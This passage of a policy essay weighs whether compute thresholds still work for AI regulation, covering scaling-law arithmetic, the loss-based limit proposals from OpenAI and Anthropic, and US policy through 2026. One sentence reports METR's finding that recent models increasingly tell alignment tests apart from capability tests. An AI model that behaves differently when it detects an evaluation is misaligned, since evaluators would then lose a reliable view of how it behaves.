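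The chart leaves out how much compute each model used, so it cannot show directly whether compute still tracks capability. But the usual scaling laws can be used to estimate roughly how much extra compute would explain the change. Under these laws, each doubling of compute cuts the loss by a similar percentage, so a fall seven times as fast takes about seven times as many doublings a year. A company that had been quadrupling its compute every year, in line with the industry trend, would have to start multiplying it by 4⁷, or about 16,000, a year. Nobody can do that, so better algorithms or data would have to explain most of the change. But a company that had been adding only 50% a year would have to multiply its compute by 1.5⁷, or about 17, a year, which is conceivable for a short period of catching up.

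In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues for something like the second case. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and spare compute within a few months. A compute threshold would have detected at least part of that jump. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member who instead sees efficiency gains as a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing how much compute went into each model. Reports like those the order required might have helped officials settle it.

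Capability also depends on more than pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 scored only slightly better on this measure than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released nearly three years earlier, and credits the progress in between almost entirely to later training and the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress on most of its measures sped up around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and letting models reason at length before answering. That reasoning uses compute each time the model runs, which a threshold for training compute does not count. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have since suggested that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which may explain why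 two capability indices show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss data.

Sastry and colleagues' partial answer is that efficiency gains help everyone, so the developers with the most compute will probably still have the most capable models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives another reason to expect this: some improvements help mainly in large training runs. In one of Davidson's invented examples, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A compute threshold is therefore still a reasonable way to find the leading developers, but it is much worse at catching a smaller company that reproduces last year's dangerous capability.

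Regulators could lower the threshold to cover that company too, but they would then also cover many small developers and bring back the problem of fixed costs. In the issue, Azhar does not discuss this trade-off, which is probably the hardest one in regulating AI through compute.

Governments could instead regulate according to what a model can do, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. According to a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, recent models are also increasingly able to tell tests of their alignment from tests of their capability, often because the environment looks fake.

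Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on common limits, defined partly by loss, and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing the company's loss curve, but noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning and has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Mowshowitz adds that companies divide up text differently and train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare.

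A government that adopted this proposal would depend on the laboratories for both the rule and the measurements. Outsiders can at least check the use of computing power through evidence such as chip purchases and electricity use.

### US policy after the order

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His AI Action Plan followed in July. According to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), its message was that regulation must not stifle innovation. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* welcomed the proposals for better evaluations but pointed out that companies still did not have to evaluate their models. Trump also dropped a Biden plan for worldwide rules on access to compute. CNAS (2025), a security think tank, describes this decision as part of a shift from restricting American AI technology abroad to promoting it.

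The US government has intervened in AI without a general law. Its action against Anthropic in early 2026 prompted Azhar's remark about the world's most aggressive regulator, which appeared in the only issue of his newsletter known to comment on American AI policy in 2025 or 2026. In June, after months of resisting federal oversight, the administration issued an executive order and a national security memorandum on AI, which *Trump's New AI Policies* (Fedasiuk and Parcover, 2026) discusses. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that AI executives who had backed deregulation now considered Trump's ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. Their complaint fits Azhar's remark. Case-by-case intervention also creates a risk of capture, because a company has more to gain from an official's favour when no general rule limits what the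 official can do.

By September the leaders of the major AI companies were asking for a slowdown and urgent federal legislation. Trump responded by alleging a "SICK conspiracy" against AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive.

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord imposes no costs on small competitors, so it avoids that form of capture, but it leaves large companies to police themselves,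 which is close to what the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared.

Some states have binding rules for frontier developers, and METR's index lists laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the revoked order, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test spares small companies those duties even if a run of that size becomes cheap.

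Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, "Trump warns against robust regulations"). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating the laboratories under its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. It had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, October 2026, "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents"). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, October 2026, "The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe").

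Unlike the accord, the FTC can compel companies to answer. But it is asking about incidents that have already happened, whereas under the 2023 order the government would have learned about a large model while the developer was still planning to train it.
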